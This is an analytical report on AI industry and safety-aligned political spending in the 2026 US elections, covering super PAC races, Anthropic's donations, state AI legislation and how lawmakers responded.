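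Individual donors also organised on online forums, where members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, urged each other to give Bores the legal maximum of $3,500 and to contact friends who lived in the district. People who named OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to Bores, Rutinel and Scott Wiener, the Californian who wrote SB 53. Gifts to a campaign are small, but the candidate decides how to spend them, unlike the money a super PAC spends on ads.

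### What Anthropic's gifts may pay for

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Many accounts treat this as election money. Bloomberg Government's headline was *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), and The American Prospect (2026) called Jobs and Democracy "Anthropic's super PAC". The company's first announcement did not rule this out. Anthropic (2026) said the money would support public education about AI and promote safeguards, but did not mention any limit on election spending.

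In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that both gifts were for education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate" at any level of government. It did not explain how Public First Action keeps the money separate, but the known figures are at least consistent with the restriction. Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic. The remaining $60 million or more could have covered the $24.3 million for the super PACs.

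The restriction matters less than it seems to, though. If Anthropic pays for Public First Action's educational work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. A 501(c)(4) group also may not make elections its main activity, so $40 million of other work increases how much it can spend on campaigning. Anthropic very likely made it easier for Public First to buy the ads for Bores, though it did not buy them itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the network, and Anthropic's restriction does not cover personal gifts.

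### Insurance for candidates who raise AI

Carson presents the network as protection for politicians who engage with AI policy. He wanted candidates to know that they "don't need to fear that the Death Star is gonna show up" if they do, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. In a June press release, which Axios quoted, he promised that "no elected official will stand alone" in supporting AI safeguards.

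A promise of this kind could limit the damage after an attack, because donors would spend money in response, as in the example of the 40 legislators. It may also make attacks less frequent if the industry network expects an expensive reply to each one. Either way, politicians have to believe the promise before they take the position, because that is when they decide whether to accept the risk.

Public First kept its promise in the one large test, spending about $13 million to support Bores against the $8.2 million that Leading the Future spent opposing him. That is good evidence that the donors will pay, but it isn't evidence that the promise emboldens anyone, because Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act before Public First existed. Public First also couldn't make up for his loss as insurance normally would, because it couldn't give him the seat.

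The network's money limits how many candidates it can protect. The $24.3 million that Public First Action passed to its super PACs would pay for fewer than two defences on that scale, and the whole $80 million would pay for only six. Leading the Future had $34 million left in October, enough for four more attacks like the one on Bores. Public First might need less money per race, since research on television ads suggests that matching the other side's airtime removes most of its advantage, but candidates in ten districts could not all count on its help.

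Safety-aligned donors do not support every candidate who favours regulation, either. In an Illinois House primary in March, Jobs and Democracy spent about $1 million against Jesse Jackson Jr., while Leading the Future's Democratic affiliate, Think Big, spent more than $1 million supporting him. Yet both groups opposed progressive candidates who wanted relatively heavy regulation, Fortune (2026) reports. Public First may help a politician who supports the disclosure rules in the RAISE Act, but its network may support the opponent of one who wants to stop companies building data centres.

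### Threats against the industry's allies

Safety-aligned donors also spent money to make politicians afraid of siding with the industry. Jackson was an early target, and he lost. Guardrails Alliance made this deterrence its main purpose. Its executive director, Shaunna Thomas, told Curi that the 2026 elections would test whether candidates who take AI industry money and oppose real regulation lose, and whether people clearly understand that money as a central reason. Fairshake had used Sherrod Brown's defeat as a similar warning to politicians.

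Gage counts 11 wins in 11 attempts to defeat politicians for Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, the Democratic group that bought ads against Senators Jon Husted and Roger Marshall. Both groups opposed Husted, so the count includes him twice, and ten politicians lost in all. Nine were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national swing.

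The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. A swing to the Democrats cannot explain his defeat, so it is the result most likely to worry other Democrats with safe seats, although one incumbent can lose for many reasons. Curi reports that some Democrats objected to Guardrails Alliance opposing members of their party, because this could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate AI.

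It is also uncertain whether politicians will blame these defeats on AI. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but larger shares named government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. Hiscott and Hendrycks say AI's influence on the results is unclear, though their employer, the Center for AI Safety, would benefit from a stronger conclusion.

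Another weakness of punishing candidates for the industry's support is that they cannot block it, because super PACs must act independently. Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina could not legally stop Leading the Future from supporting her in the primary. A nervous candidate can still publicly reject such support or adopt a position that makes it unlikely. If Guardrails Alliance wants to change what politicians say about AI, it has to make clear that rejecting the industry's position would be enough to avoid an attack.

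### Did the industry respond with more money?

Counter-spending could also hurt candidates by drawing more industry money into their races. Adam Kovacevich of the trade group Chamber of Progress thinks Anthropic started this cycle. He told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's growing role in AI legislation, and that without that role he didn't think "any of this would have happened necessarily". Anthropic had given cautious support to an amended version of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed other state bills.

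If Kovacevich is right, the industry was reacting to Anthropic's lobbying. Leading the Future was founded before Public First, so Public First's election spending cannot have prompted its creation. There is little sign since then that counter-spending attracted more industry money. Leading the Future received no major recorded gift after 11 February 2026, the day before Anthropic announced its first donation. It also spent less against Bores than the $10 million it had promised before Public First spent anything on the race.

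Nothing public suggests that accepting help from Public First made the industry's attack on a candidate larger, but other factors could have hidden an escalation. Greg Brockman withheld a second donation partly because of anger inside OpenAI, and Leading the Future's 501(c)(4) group may have received money it did not have to disclose.

The industry's threats prompted some donors to fund the other side. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began donating after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising. He did not want a repeat of 2024, when he thought crypto money had shaped most candidates' positions. He said the idea that politicians could not speak because a "deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" would pursue them "motivates me to step in". Other donors told Curi that they cared less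 about party or particular policies than about the industry silencing candidates.

These donors helped Bores because Leading the Future had announced its threat. An industry group that wanted to avoid creating opponents would do better to threaten politicians privately. Eliosoff would not hear about the threats, and the politicians would have no public threat to cite when asking for donations.

### Carrick Flynn and the cost of a rich friend

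Support from a wealthy outsider can hurt a candidate. The best-known example is Carrick Flynn, a researcher on pandemic prevention and AI policy who had never held office when he ran for the House in Oregon's new 6th District in 2022. Protect Our Future, a super PAC financed by Sam Bankman-Fried, spent more than $10 million supporting him in the Democratic primary. Bankman-Fried was then the billionaire head of the crypto exchange FTX and a prominent donor to effective altruist causes.

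The money made Flynn well known in the district, but it also became the main story about him. Rivals asked why a crypto billionaire cared so much about a House seat in Oregon. When House Majority PAC, a super PAC close to the Democratic leadership, added almost $1 million, other candidates in the race jointly condemned the spending. Flynn lost to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, who received about twice as many votes.

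Flynn might have done even worse without the ads, so his defeat does not prove that the money lost him votes. But it suggests that $10 million cannot make up for a weak local base, and the money gave his opponents an argument they could spread without spending much. Bores was better placed because he had a record in the state legislature and because Leading the Future's attack made it obvious to voters why outsiders were helping him. He came within about four points of winning, even though his rivals argued that he was caught up in a feud between two AI companies.

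Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman from North Carolina, had no such attack to point to. Nida Allam, a Durham County commissioner, challenged her in the March 2026 primary in the state's 4th District. Jobs and Democracy spent about $1.6 million supporting Foushee, mostly near the end of the race. The Intercept (2026) says that Allam accused Foushee in her last ad of benefiting from "the same AI corporation who powered Trump's attacks on Iran", and that the US military had reportedly used Anthropic's Claude model in the strikes. Allam also campaigned against Foushee's AI backers and a proposed AI data centre in the district.

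Foushee won by about 1,200 votes. NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left* quotes Allam's claim that "the AI lobby just bought its first seat in Congress". Chris Cooper, a political scientist in North Carolina, was less sure that the money was a political liability and thought it unlikely to become as toxic among Democrats as money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby.

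The result is compatible with either effect. If 600 of Foushee's voters had chosen Allam, the two would have tied. At the average effect that Kalla and Broockman found in primaries, contacting 15,000 voters once could move 600 of them, so the $1.6 million may well have kept Foushee in her seat. But the source of the money may have pushed other voters towards Allam and made the race closer than if an ordinary Democratic group had run the same ads.

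Cooper spoke in March, and AI money became more unpopular during the summer. Guardrails Alliance encouraged this because it wants to make such money "politically toxic". That goal conflicts with Public First's. Voters may not distinguish a network that Anthropic supports from one that Andreessen Horowitz funds, so the more Guardrails Alliance succeeds, the more a candidate risks by accepting Public First's protection.

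Some candidates can avoid this problem by attacking AI money and taking none of it. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose AI transparency bill the White House opposed, criticised AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money during his campaign for the state Senate. Axios reports that he won and plans to keep working on AI policy.

### Races with and without counter-spending

The following races had money from safety-aligned donors, industry money or both. The industry column includes only AI groups, not crypto groups.

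| Race | Safety-aligned money | Industry money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 8th District | $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in the primary, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | None reported | Rutinel won |
| North Carolina, 4th District, Democratic primary | About $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | None reported | Foushee won |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | None reported | Marques won the primary but lost in November |
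| Nebraska, Republican Senate primary | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts | None reported | Ricketts won |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout (R) | $509,000 for Buckhout in the primary | Buckhout lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Guardrails Alliance opposed Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 for Flint | Flint lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | None from Guardrails Alliance or Tomorrow Together | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |

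According to Gage, the last three were the only competitive general elections in which Leading the Future chose a side and lost. Guardrails Alliance opposed the network's candidate in two of them and stayed out of the third. Since all three candidates lost, the comparison does not suggest that Guardrails Alliance's money was needed to defeat them, though it cannot rule out an effect on the vote margins. All three were also Republicans running in a Democratic year.

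The clearest difference between candidates on AI was in Colorado's 8th District primary. As a state legislator, Rutinel had voted for two bills to limit AI. His opponent, Shannon Bird, had opposed an AI bill in 2024 because she thought it was too strict. Axios' *AI leaders pour millions into 8th District primary* (2026) counted $5.5 million of television advertising for Rutinel or against Bird from groups with ties to the technology industry, compared with about $1.7 million for Bird from groups that support women candidates and reproductive rights.

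Most of that $5.5 million came from Latino political groups, which had their own reasons to support a Latino candidate in a district with many Latino voters. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and his wife gave $2 million to one of these groups, and another does not report its donors. Only Larsen's $977,000 clearly concerned AI policy. Rutinel then beat the Republican incumbent, Evans, in a seat Democrats could hope to win in a good year. Rutinel is the kind of legislator safety-aligned donors want in Congress, but no industry group was trying to stop him.

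In Alabama, Public First's Republican affiliate supported Marques, who already had Trump's endorsement and beat five others for the nomination. Trump would have carried the redrawn district by 14 points in 2024, according to Alabama Daily News, so Public First had reason to think it was helping a future congressman for little money. The Democrat, Shomari Figures, won anyway. In Nebraska, Public First and a crypto super PAC both supported Senator Ricketts in his primary. Neither race tested whether money can protect a candidate from the AI industry.

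Voters probably heard little about AI from the safety-aligned groups' ads. Koltai found that Public First's affiliates did not mention AI in their ads for two Texas candidates, Republican Carlos De La Cruz and Democrat Colin Allred. Filings for the other races, such as those listing television ads for Rutinel (FEC, 2026) and mailers for Marques (FEC, 2026), record the format and amount of spending but not the message. In North Carolina's 4th District and in South Carolina, the candidates who talked most about AI were those campaigning against AI money.

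Gage notes that the Democrats Public First backed generally won in November and the Republicans generally lost. The affiliates share a founder, a purpose and many donors, so party explains the difference much better than anything they did. The networks also choose their races. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) found that no major crypto or AI network supported an underdog. A fair test of the spending's effect would require donors to help some threatened candidates and leave similar ones alone, and neither side has any reason to do that.

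### Does Anthropic pay for rules that suit it?

Campaign Legal Center puts Anthropic and OpenAI in the same small group of companies and investors spending to get the policies they prefer. It argues that when an industry's main companies dominate the debate about their own regulation, the public's concerns come second. On this view, two rival companies spending against each other still leaves everyone else out. Molly White likewise told NPR that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic", as Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* reports.

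Anthropic has plausible commercial reasons to support regulation. It already publishes the kind of safety policies that the new state laws require, so complying costs it less than it would cost a competitor starting from scratch. Strict rules could also discourage new companies from building frontier models, and the export controls on advanced chips that Anthropic supports would hold back its Chinese competitors.

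The company replied to part of this criticism when it announced its first gift, saying that effective rules mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less" and that transparency requirements should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. Exempting smaller developers answers the charge that the rules would crush start-ups, at least until a start-up grows large enough to compete. In July the company said that governments should also be able to fine developers and ultimately to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. The company would be among the first to suffer from such a power because it has some of the most capable models.

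That is the best reason to think that Anthropic wants more than an advantage over its rivals. But supporting a proposal commits Anthropic to little while Congress shows no sign of passing it. A better test would be whether Public First supports a candidate whose policies would hurt Anthropic and help its competitors. The 4th District primary in North Carolina suggests self-interest, because Public First opposed a candidate who wanted a moratorium on data centres, which Anthropic depends on. But Public First may have preferred the incumbent because she was likely to win and also said she wanted to regulate AI.

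Politicians who want protection need to know which positions the donors will defend, but they don't need to settle what Anthropic's motives are. If the spending even loosely follows the company's interests, a legislator who wants audits and incident reports can rely on it, but one who wants to limit computing power or tax AI companies can rely on it much less.

### Relying on one company

Public First depends on Anthropic less than its critics suggest. If it had raised $80 million by the end of June and received another $20 million from Anthropic in July, Anthropic has supplied at most 40% of the total. None of Anthropic's money may go to elections. If Anthropic stopped giving, Public First would still have other donors to pay for ads.

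However, those donors may not be independent of Anthropic. Amodei and other Anthropic employees gave to the network's super PACs, and Larsen, who spent separately on the same side, is an investor in the company. How much they can give rises and falls with the company's value. Flynn's backer, Bankman-Fried, is an extreme example. FTX collapsed six months after the Oregon primary, and money that had seemed almost unlimited in May was gone by the end of the year. Candidates who had planned on his help in 2024 had to find someone else.

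Anthropic, valued at close to $1 trillion, is a much larger business than FTX was, and it plans to sell shares to the public. A listing could give its employees and early investors more cash and so increase their donations. It would also bring in new shareholders, who may dislike political fights. Bruce Freed, who runs a non-profit that promotes disclosure of corporate political spending, told Fearn that executives' contributions "can pose a serious risk to a company". Freed was discussing Brockman and OpenAI, but Amodei's donations raise the same concern. Trump's allies have also begun attacking Anthropic and the safety groups around it, which could make Republicans less willing to accept its support.

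A candidate planning a campaign for 2028 can be fairly sure that Public First is willing to spend heavily, because it has done so once, for Bores. The candidate cannot be sure how much money the group will have, or whether it would make the same effort for someone less famous. Leading the Future's funding is also uncertain, since it depends mainly on two investors. But uncertainty hurts Public First more, because even a small chance of attack can worry a cautious politician, who would need to be confident of help to feel protected.

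## How lawmakers and parties responded

In the spring of 2026, senior Democratic consultants advised midterm candidates not to antagonise the AI industry's political groups, even though the party's own polls showed wide support for tougher AI rules. The Financial Times article *Democrats fear Big Tech lobby groups as AI fight looms* reported the advice, which party strategists and people close to four campaigns confirmed anonymously.

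This is the clearest evidence that candidates' advisers expected the attacks to hurt and linked them to AI. Anonymous insiders gain little by admitting their side is afraid. But four campaigns are a small share of the hundreds that Democrats ran, and candidates do not always follow their consultants' advice.

### Testimony before the New York primary

Alex Jacquez, a former White House adviser who runs policy at the progressive group Groundwork Collaborative, told the newspaper that there was "definitely" a chilling effect on campaigns. He said many candidates have little to gain from raising AI and could face $20 million in hostile spending, so for them "it is going to be easier to say nothing". These are candidates for whom R, the value of taking the position in the earlier condition, is small. Jacquez's group wants to limit corporate power, so he has some interest in presenting the money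 as dangerous. His figure is more than twice what Leading the Future spent against Alex Bores, so if candidates shared his estimate, they feared a larger attack than the network ever made.

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, who was raising money for Democratic candidates around the country, agreed that corporate money "always" has a chilling effect in both parties. The reporters supplied the words "chilling effect" in his answer, and he did not name anyone who had gone quiet. His remark suggests that senior Democrats found the claim believable, but it is weaker evidence that AI money had changed any particular campaign.

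Two strategists for outspoken Democrats disagreed with the advice. Alyssa Cass, who worked for Bores, described "a culture of fear that is divorced from the reality on the ground". Cooper Teboe, who advises Ro Khanna, a California congressman, called criticism of AI about the best political fight available. Both had clients who were already criticizing AI, so both wanted donors and reporters to think it was good politics. Cass acknowledged that other Democrats were afraid but thought they were wrong to be. Her account is useful evidence of that fear because a campaign trying to look strong would rather say that nobody fears its opponent.

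The Financial Times found that only a handful of Democrats besides Bores had put AI at the centre of their campaigns, among them Mallory McMorrow and Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan and Scott Wiener in California. Fear of super PAC spending could explain why so few did, but so could the fact that voters ranked AI low among their concerns. A candidate with a thirty-second television ad will usually talk about prices, even without the threat of super PAC spending.

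Some Democrats had another reason for caution. In January 2026, political consultants and advocates told Axios that members of the party might fear losing more support from Silicon Valley, which had moved sharply to the right. The fear of losing donors may keep politicians as quiet as the fear of attack ads, but counter-spending on ads would not reassure those worried about donors.

State legislators who had already taken up AI regulation sounded less worried. In September 2025, a month after Leading the Future launched, Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat, and Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, said in a joint statement that the country would succeed in AI by "earning public trust, not by steamrolling statehouses". Jenkins reports that the two lead a national task force on state AI policy, so they had more to lose by backing down than most of their colleagues. Press coverage may miss legislators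 who quietly dropped the issue, because reporters seek out people like Priestley and Fiefia for comment and those who dropped it have no reason to respond.

Bores's own warning that the spending would frighten other lawmakers away from AI carries little weight, since he was its target.

### After the primary

Politico reported a few days after Bores's defeat that politicians no longer feared the industry's super PACs. Its strongest evidence came from a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy, who said the network was unlikely to run another negative campaign like the one against Bores. This statement went against the network's interest, because a group that wants to deter politicians would not want them to know it has stopped attacking. The network's later spending fits the prediction.

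Most of the other people quoted in the article were participants in the dispute. Nathan Calvin said that politicians no longer seemed particularly afraid of the network, but his group, Encode, had started a small political committee in California in 2025. Brad Carson of Public First called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", and said he would welcome another fight because it would draw attention to AI safety. Carson needs politicians to believe that his network can protect them. Adam Kovacevich, whose trade group represents technology companies, answered that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed".

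Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser whom OpenAI had just hired to lead a strategy team, suggested that Leading the Future should perhaps have supported Bores, since the winner, Micah Lasher, wanted a moratorium on data centres and Bores did not. OpenAI was by then keeping its distance from Leading the Future, so Ball had no reason to defend it, but his point holds regardless, because a group that punishes a legislator for one bill may help elect someone who is worse for its donors.

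None of these witnesses is a lawmaker who was once afraid of the network and no longer is. The closest example is Fiefia, but he never appeared to be afraid. After winning his state Senate primary, he told Axios, "The chamber may change, but the issues and my focus won't." The testimony is therefore stronger evidence that advisers feared the network in the spring than that they had stopped fearing it by July.

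### The Senate vote before the threats

The best baseline for judging how lawmakers responded to Leading the Future is a Senate vote from the summer of 2025, before the group existed. In May, the House had passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Even Ted Cruz of Texas, its chief sponsor in the Senate, voted for removal, according to Curi (2026) in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*.

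Cruz's vote shows why the margin overstates the Senate's support for state regulation. Once the moratorium was certain to lose, its supporters had nothing to gain by voting for it. *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reports that Chris Murphy, the Connecticut Democrat, said in November 2025 that senators had acted because people "want to be protected from abuse". That may explain many of the 99 votes, though not all of them.

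If the industry's threats had worked on Congress as Fairshake's donors hoped their own would, senators who voted to protect state AI laws in July 2025 should have become more willing to override them. A second roll call would test this, but by mid-September 2026 none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. After more than a year of trying, the industry's networks had not obtained the federal override they wanted. They may still have slowed the writing of strict federal rules, which is easier because most bills in Congress fail even without organized opposition.

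### State bills after August 2025

State legislatures were busier. Jenkins cites a count of nearly 1,100 AI bills across the 50 states in 2025, and Levy reports that legislators, including Republicans, had introduced even more by June 2026.

A rising number of bills does not rule out deterrence, because legislators may file more bills while asking less of companies. Levy reports that after governors vetoed or derailed several broad bills, including attempts to hold developers responsible for bias, legislators returned with narrower ones. The governors' vetoes are therefore a more likely explanation for the narrower bills than the super PACs are.

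| State | What happened in 2026 | Pressure on record |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Passed SB 315, with independent audits of large developers | A trade group opposed the audits, while OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill |
| Colorado | Replaced its 2024 law on AI discrimination with a weaker one | The governor, plus lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department |
| Connecticut | Passed rules on companion chatbots, hiring and labelling of AI content | None reported |
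| Utah | Safety bill for large developers stalled, but a labelling rule passed | White House memo |
| Florida | Bill passed the Senate but never reached the House floor | The House speaker cited Trump's position |
| Ohio | Sponsor began rewriting a bill to deny AI legal personhood | Sponsor planned to consult the White House |

Illinois is the strongest case against deterrence. Leading the Future had named it among its first four states, yet SB 315 passed the House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, according to Capitol News Illinois. The bill also requires the outside audits that Bores had dropped from the RAISE Act, and legislators kept them over the objections of the trade group TechNet. A TechNet representative complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to Springfield Business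 Journal.

The vote was less risky for legislators than it looks, for three reasons. OpenAI told a state Senate committee in April that it was open to a coordinated approach led by the states, and Anthropic says in a statement published by Illinois Senate Democrats that it was the first AI lab to support the bill. Legislators had less reason to expect an attack from the industry when the country's two best-known developers were in favour. A unanimous vote also leaves a super PAC network only the sponsors to single out, as in the example of the 40 legislators.

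The election calendar also made it less risky to vote for the bill. Illinois had held its primaries in March, and the bill was still in committee on 20 May, so a network that wanted to punish a yes vote in a primary would have had to wait two years. Legislators had also just seen industry money do poorly, with only one of the four state candidates backed by Meta's group in Illinois winning a primary, as the Financial Times reported. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July and said that many in Washington had not passed a similar law because they were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Pritzker is a possible presidential candidate and gains from the contrast with Congress.

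In May 2026, Colorado revised a 2024 law meant to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and medical care. The new version mainly requires companies to tell people when a system influences such a decision. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor, had pressed for a weaker law, xAI and the Justice Department had sued, and Trump's executive order had named no state law except Colorado's. Any of these pressures could have led to the revision without a super PAC.

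Connecticut's new rules bar companion chatbots from talking to anyone under 18 unless developers have programmed them not to encourage self-destructive behaviour and have given parents tools to manage the child's use. Employers there must also tell applicants when AI is involved in hiring. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, all run by Republicans, passed chatbot laws as well. Leading the Future says it also wants to protect children, so legislators who regulate chatbots for teenagers are not defying the network, and these laws cannot show whether its threat worked. That can be judged only from bills on the development of frontier models, such as those in Illinois and Utah.

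### White House pressure on Republican states

Legislators in Republican states feared the president more than any donor. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* reports that the administration told states not to regulate AI, with few exceptions, until Congress acted, while it prepared a list of "onerous" laws to refer to the Justice Department. In Utah, Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, which had supported the safety bill, said the White House memo arrived mid-session and caused "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it".

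Her explanation is specific about the timing and the mechanism, and the people who killed the bill gave no competing one. In Utah, therefore, a threat did stop an AI safety bill, but it came from the president rather than an industry super PAC. One sentence was enough to remind legislators that he could cut off federal money, send lawyers or endorse a primary opponent.

Some lawmakers objected publicly even under this much stronger pressure. Fifty Republican state lawmakers signed a letter telling Trump they were "deeply concerned" by officials' efforts to make legislators in Utah and elsewhere drop AI bills. In the passages Axios quotes, they criticized the White House but not super PACs. One signer, Thad Claggett of Ohio, was rewriting his own bill and said he would ask for the administration's views once it was ready. He protested publicly but left room for the White House to influence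 the text, so counting legislators as either defiant or silent would miss his position.

The super PAC networks may have added to this pressure without any record of it. A Utah Republican who gave in to the White House also avoided a fight with Leading the Future, and could not say afterwards how much each had mattered. But because the presidential threat was enough to explain the outcome, these states provide no independent evidence that the donors' threat worked.

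### Disavowals, pledges and the Democratic Party

In April 2026, Leading the Future endorsed five House Democrats. Within days, a coalition of 14 children's safety, disability rights and technology groups asked Democrats, including Yvette Clarke, Josh Gottheimer, Jimmy Gomez, Sam Liccardo and Suhas Subramanyam, to reject the support. The groups argued in The Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026) that the network's donors also financed Trump and that its pre-emption plans would end state laws protecting children.

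A disavowal would not have stopped the spending, but donors and voters would have learned something from it, because the member would have been risking help they were likely to receive. It is unclear whether any of the five disavowed the network. Gomez lost his seat in November after Guardrails Alliance opposed him, which may make the next such letter harder to ignore.

The organisers of QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT, issued a more formal pledge. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* says more than 50 organisations joined its call for politicians to refuse Leading the Future's money. The pledge's signers include Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts, Representatives Greg Casar of Texas and Pat Ryan of New York, and candidates such as Tom Perriello in Virginia and Angela Gonzales-Torres, who ran for Gomez's seat. Ryan wrote that the network's donors were trying to buy elections "to silence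 us".

Signing such a pledge invites attack, which is nearly the opposite of being deterred. But most signers gave up little, because Leading the Future was never likely to spend money helping candidates like Ed Markey. The pledge also names only that network, so signers can still accept support from Public First. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez went further, promising to take nothing from any AI interest and urging other candidates to do the same. By October, Casar, who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wanted all Democrats to reject AI billionaires' money. According to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* (2026), he thought the effort to make the network "as toxic as AIPAC" was having an impact.

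The Democratic National Committee does not appear to have adopted a resolution on AI money. At its April 2026 meeting, its chair, Ken Martin, pressed for steps against corporate and undisclosed money in the party's elections, but members did not pass a resolution aimed specifically at AIPAC. Zogby (2026), in *A Major Taboo Was Broken at the DNC Last Weekend*, still found the debate more open than any in 33 years on the committee.

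Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, announced a commission to develop AI policy in December 2025, about three weeks after Leading the Future named Bores as its target. He said the commission would produce "an aggressive framework" for Congress. The Financial Times describes its co-chairs as mostly moderate and friendly to business, and one of them was among the five candidates Leading the Future's network endorsed in April. Goldstein (2026) found in *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* that the commission's five members had received outsized support from super PACs, executives and investors linked to AI.

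The network endorsed the co-chair four months after the appointment, which makes it hard to see the commission as a product of the money. The post may instead have attracted the support. Jeffries may also have chosen members whom technology companies would talk to because he wanted to keep donors, a motive consultants described to Axios the following month. But he could have made the same choices to protect vulnerable members by keeping the subject in a committee, or simply to get a workable bill.

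In August, Democrats still had no common position on AI. Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) found only separate proposals, mostly from the party's left, with little support from other members. It also notes that parties do not normally write platforms for midterm elections, so the absence of one is weak evidence that anyone deterred the party from writing it.

### Republicans between Trump and the populists

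Republicans were divided over AI before the super PACs had spent much. In November 2025, when the White House revived the idea of blocking state AI laws, Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia wrote that states "must retain the right to regulate" AI. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies told Weigel that the policy was unpopular because Trump's main adviser on it, David Sacks, represented the technology industry rather than the party's voters.

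Greene announced a few days later that she was leaving Congress. If she had already decided to leave, neither Trump nor a super PAC could threaten her seat. Ron DeSantis, the most prominent Republican to keep pressing for state rules, was finishing his last term as governor and is widely expected to run for president. If the threat of losing a seat deters politicians, those who are leaving theirs would be expected to speak up first. Republicans facing a primary had to weigh Trump, the industry's donors and their own voters, and the first two were usually on the same side.

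From the autumn of 2026, Republicans who followed the White House also faced a threat. Tomorrow Together, the Democratic group, planned $4 million of ads against four House members: Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin, Juan Ciscomani of Arizona, Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania and Tom Barrett of Michigan. All four had voted in May 2025 for the budget bill that contained the moratorium on state AI laws. In the group's own polls of the four districts, voters were more worried about blocking state AI laws than about data centres, and they trusted Democrats over Republicans by seven to ten points to hold AI executives accountable.

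A poll that a group commissions to support its own ads deserves some suspicion, and the four men had voted for an entire budget, not just a moratorium. Still, the ads made a technical vote for the industry's position a possible political liability. A Republican asked to support pre-emption in 2027 now has to weigh that risk against the risk of opposing Leading the Future.

### Data centres as a campaign issue

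Politicians in both parties defied the industry most openly over data centres. In November 2025, Democrats Mikie Sherrill of New Jersey and Abigail Spanberger of Virginia won governorships after criticising data centres, which voters blamed for higher electricity bills. Weigel reports that Democrats won wherever they campaigned on limits to AI, though in such a good year for the party they also won in many places where they did not raise the issue.

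In late 2025, Bernie Sanders became the first member of Congress to support a national moratorium on data centres. Most Democrats whom reporters asked about the idea rejected it. One House Democratic aide told Axios that simply condemning data centres carried "equal political risk" because the party might look short-sighted.

By August 2026 candidates across the country were calling for pauses. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) lists Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, who wanted a one-year moratorium, and Stacy Garrity, the Republican nominee for governor of Pennsylvania. Amy Acton, the Democrat running for governor of Ohio, favoured a conditional moratorium. Pritzker revoked tax breaks for data centres, and Josh Shapiro's administration in Pennsylvania attacked "irresponsible" ones. Both moves reversed earlier policy. New York was the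 only state to pass a moratorium, which lasts one year and covers the largest sites.

A pause on data centre construction threatens AI companies' plans more directly than a duty to publish safety reports, so politicians who mainly feared the industry's money would have avoided supporting one above all. Politicians did avoid the issue in 2025, but they changed their minds within a year as opposition spread among their voters, even though Leading the Future still had tens of millions of dollars. Public anger made supporting a pause valuable enough to outweigh the threat. New York passed its moratorium even though the network had spent more there than in any other state, so the attack on Bores did not protect the industry there from a much more expensive rule.

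It is also hard to isolate any one politician over data centres, because local residents, unions, utilities and farmers all take sides. A candidate who takes a position that many others share faces less risk than the sponsor of a technical bill.

### Safety, or jobs, children and electricity bills

Politicians talked about AI much more by the autumn, but most did not discuss the risks that SB 53 and the RAISE Act address. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) describes an analysis of nearly 30,000 posts on X and 3,868 press releases by possible Democratic presidential candidates between January and mid-October. Mentions of technology nearly quadrupled in the posts and nearly tripled in the press releases, where only jobs and the economy came up more often. The mentions were most often about data centres and bans on phones in schools. Reset Tech,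 a non-profit that favours regulation, paid for the analysis. It would have liked to find more interest in AI rules, which makes the reported focus on phones and power bills more believable.

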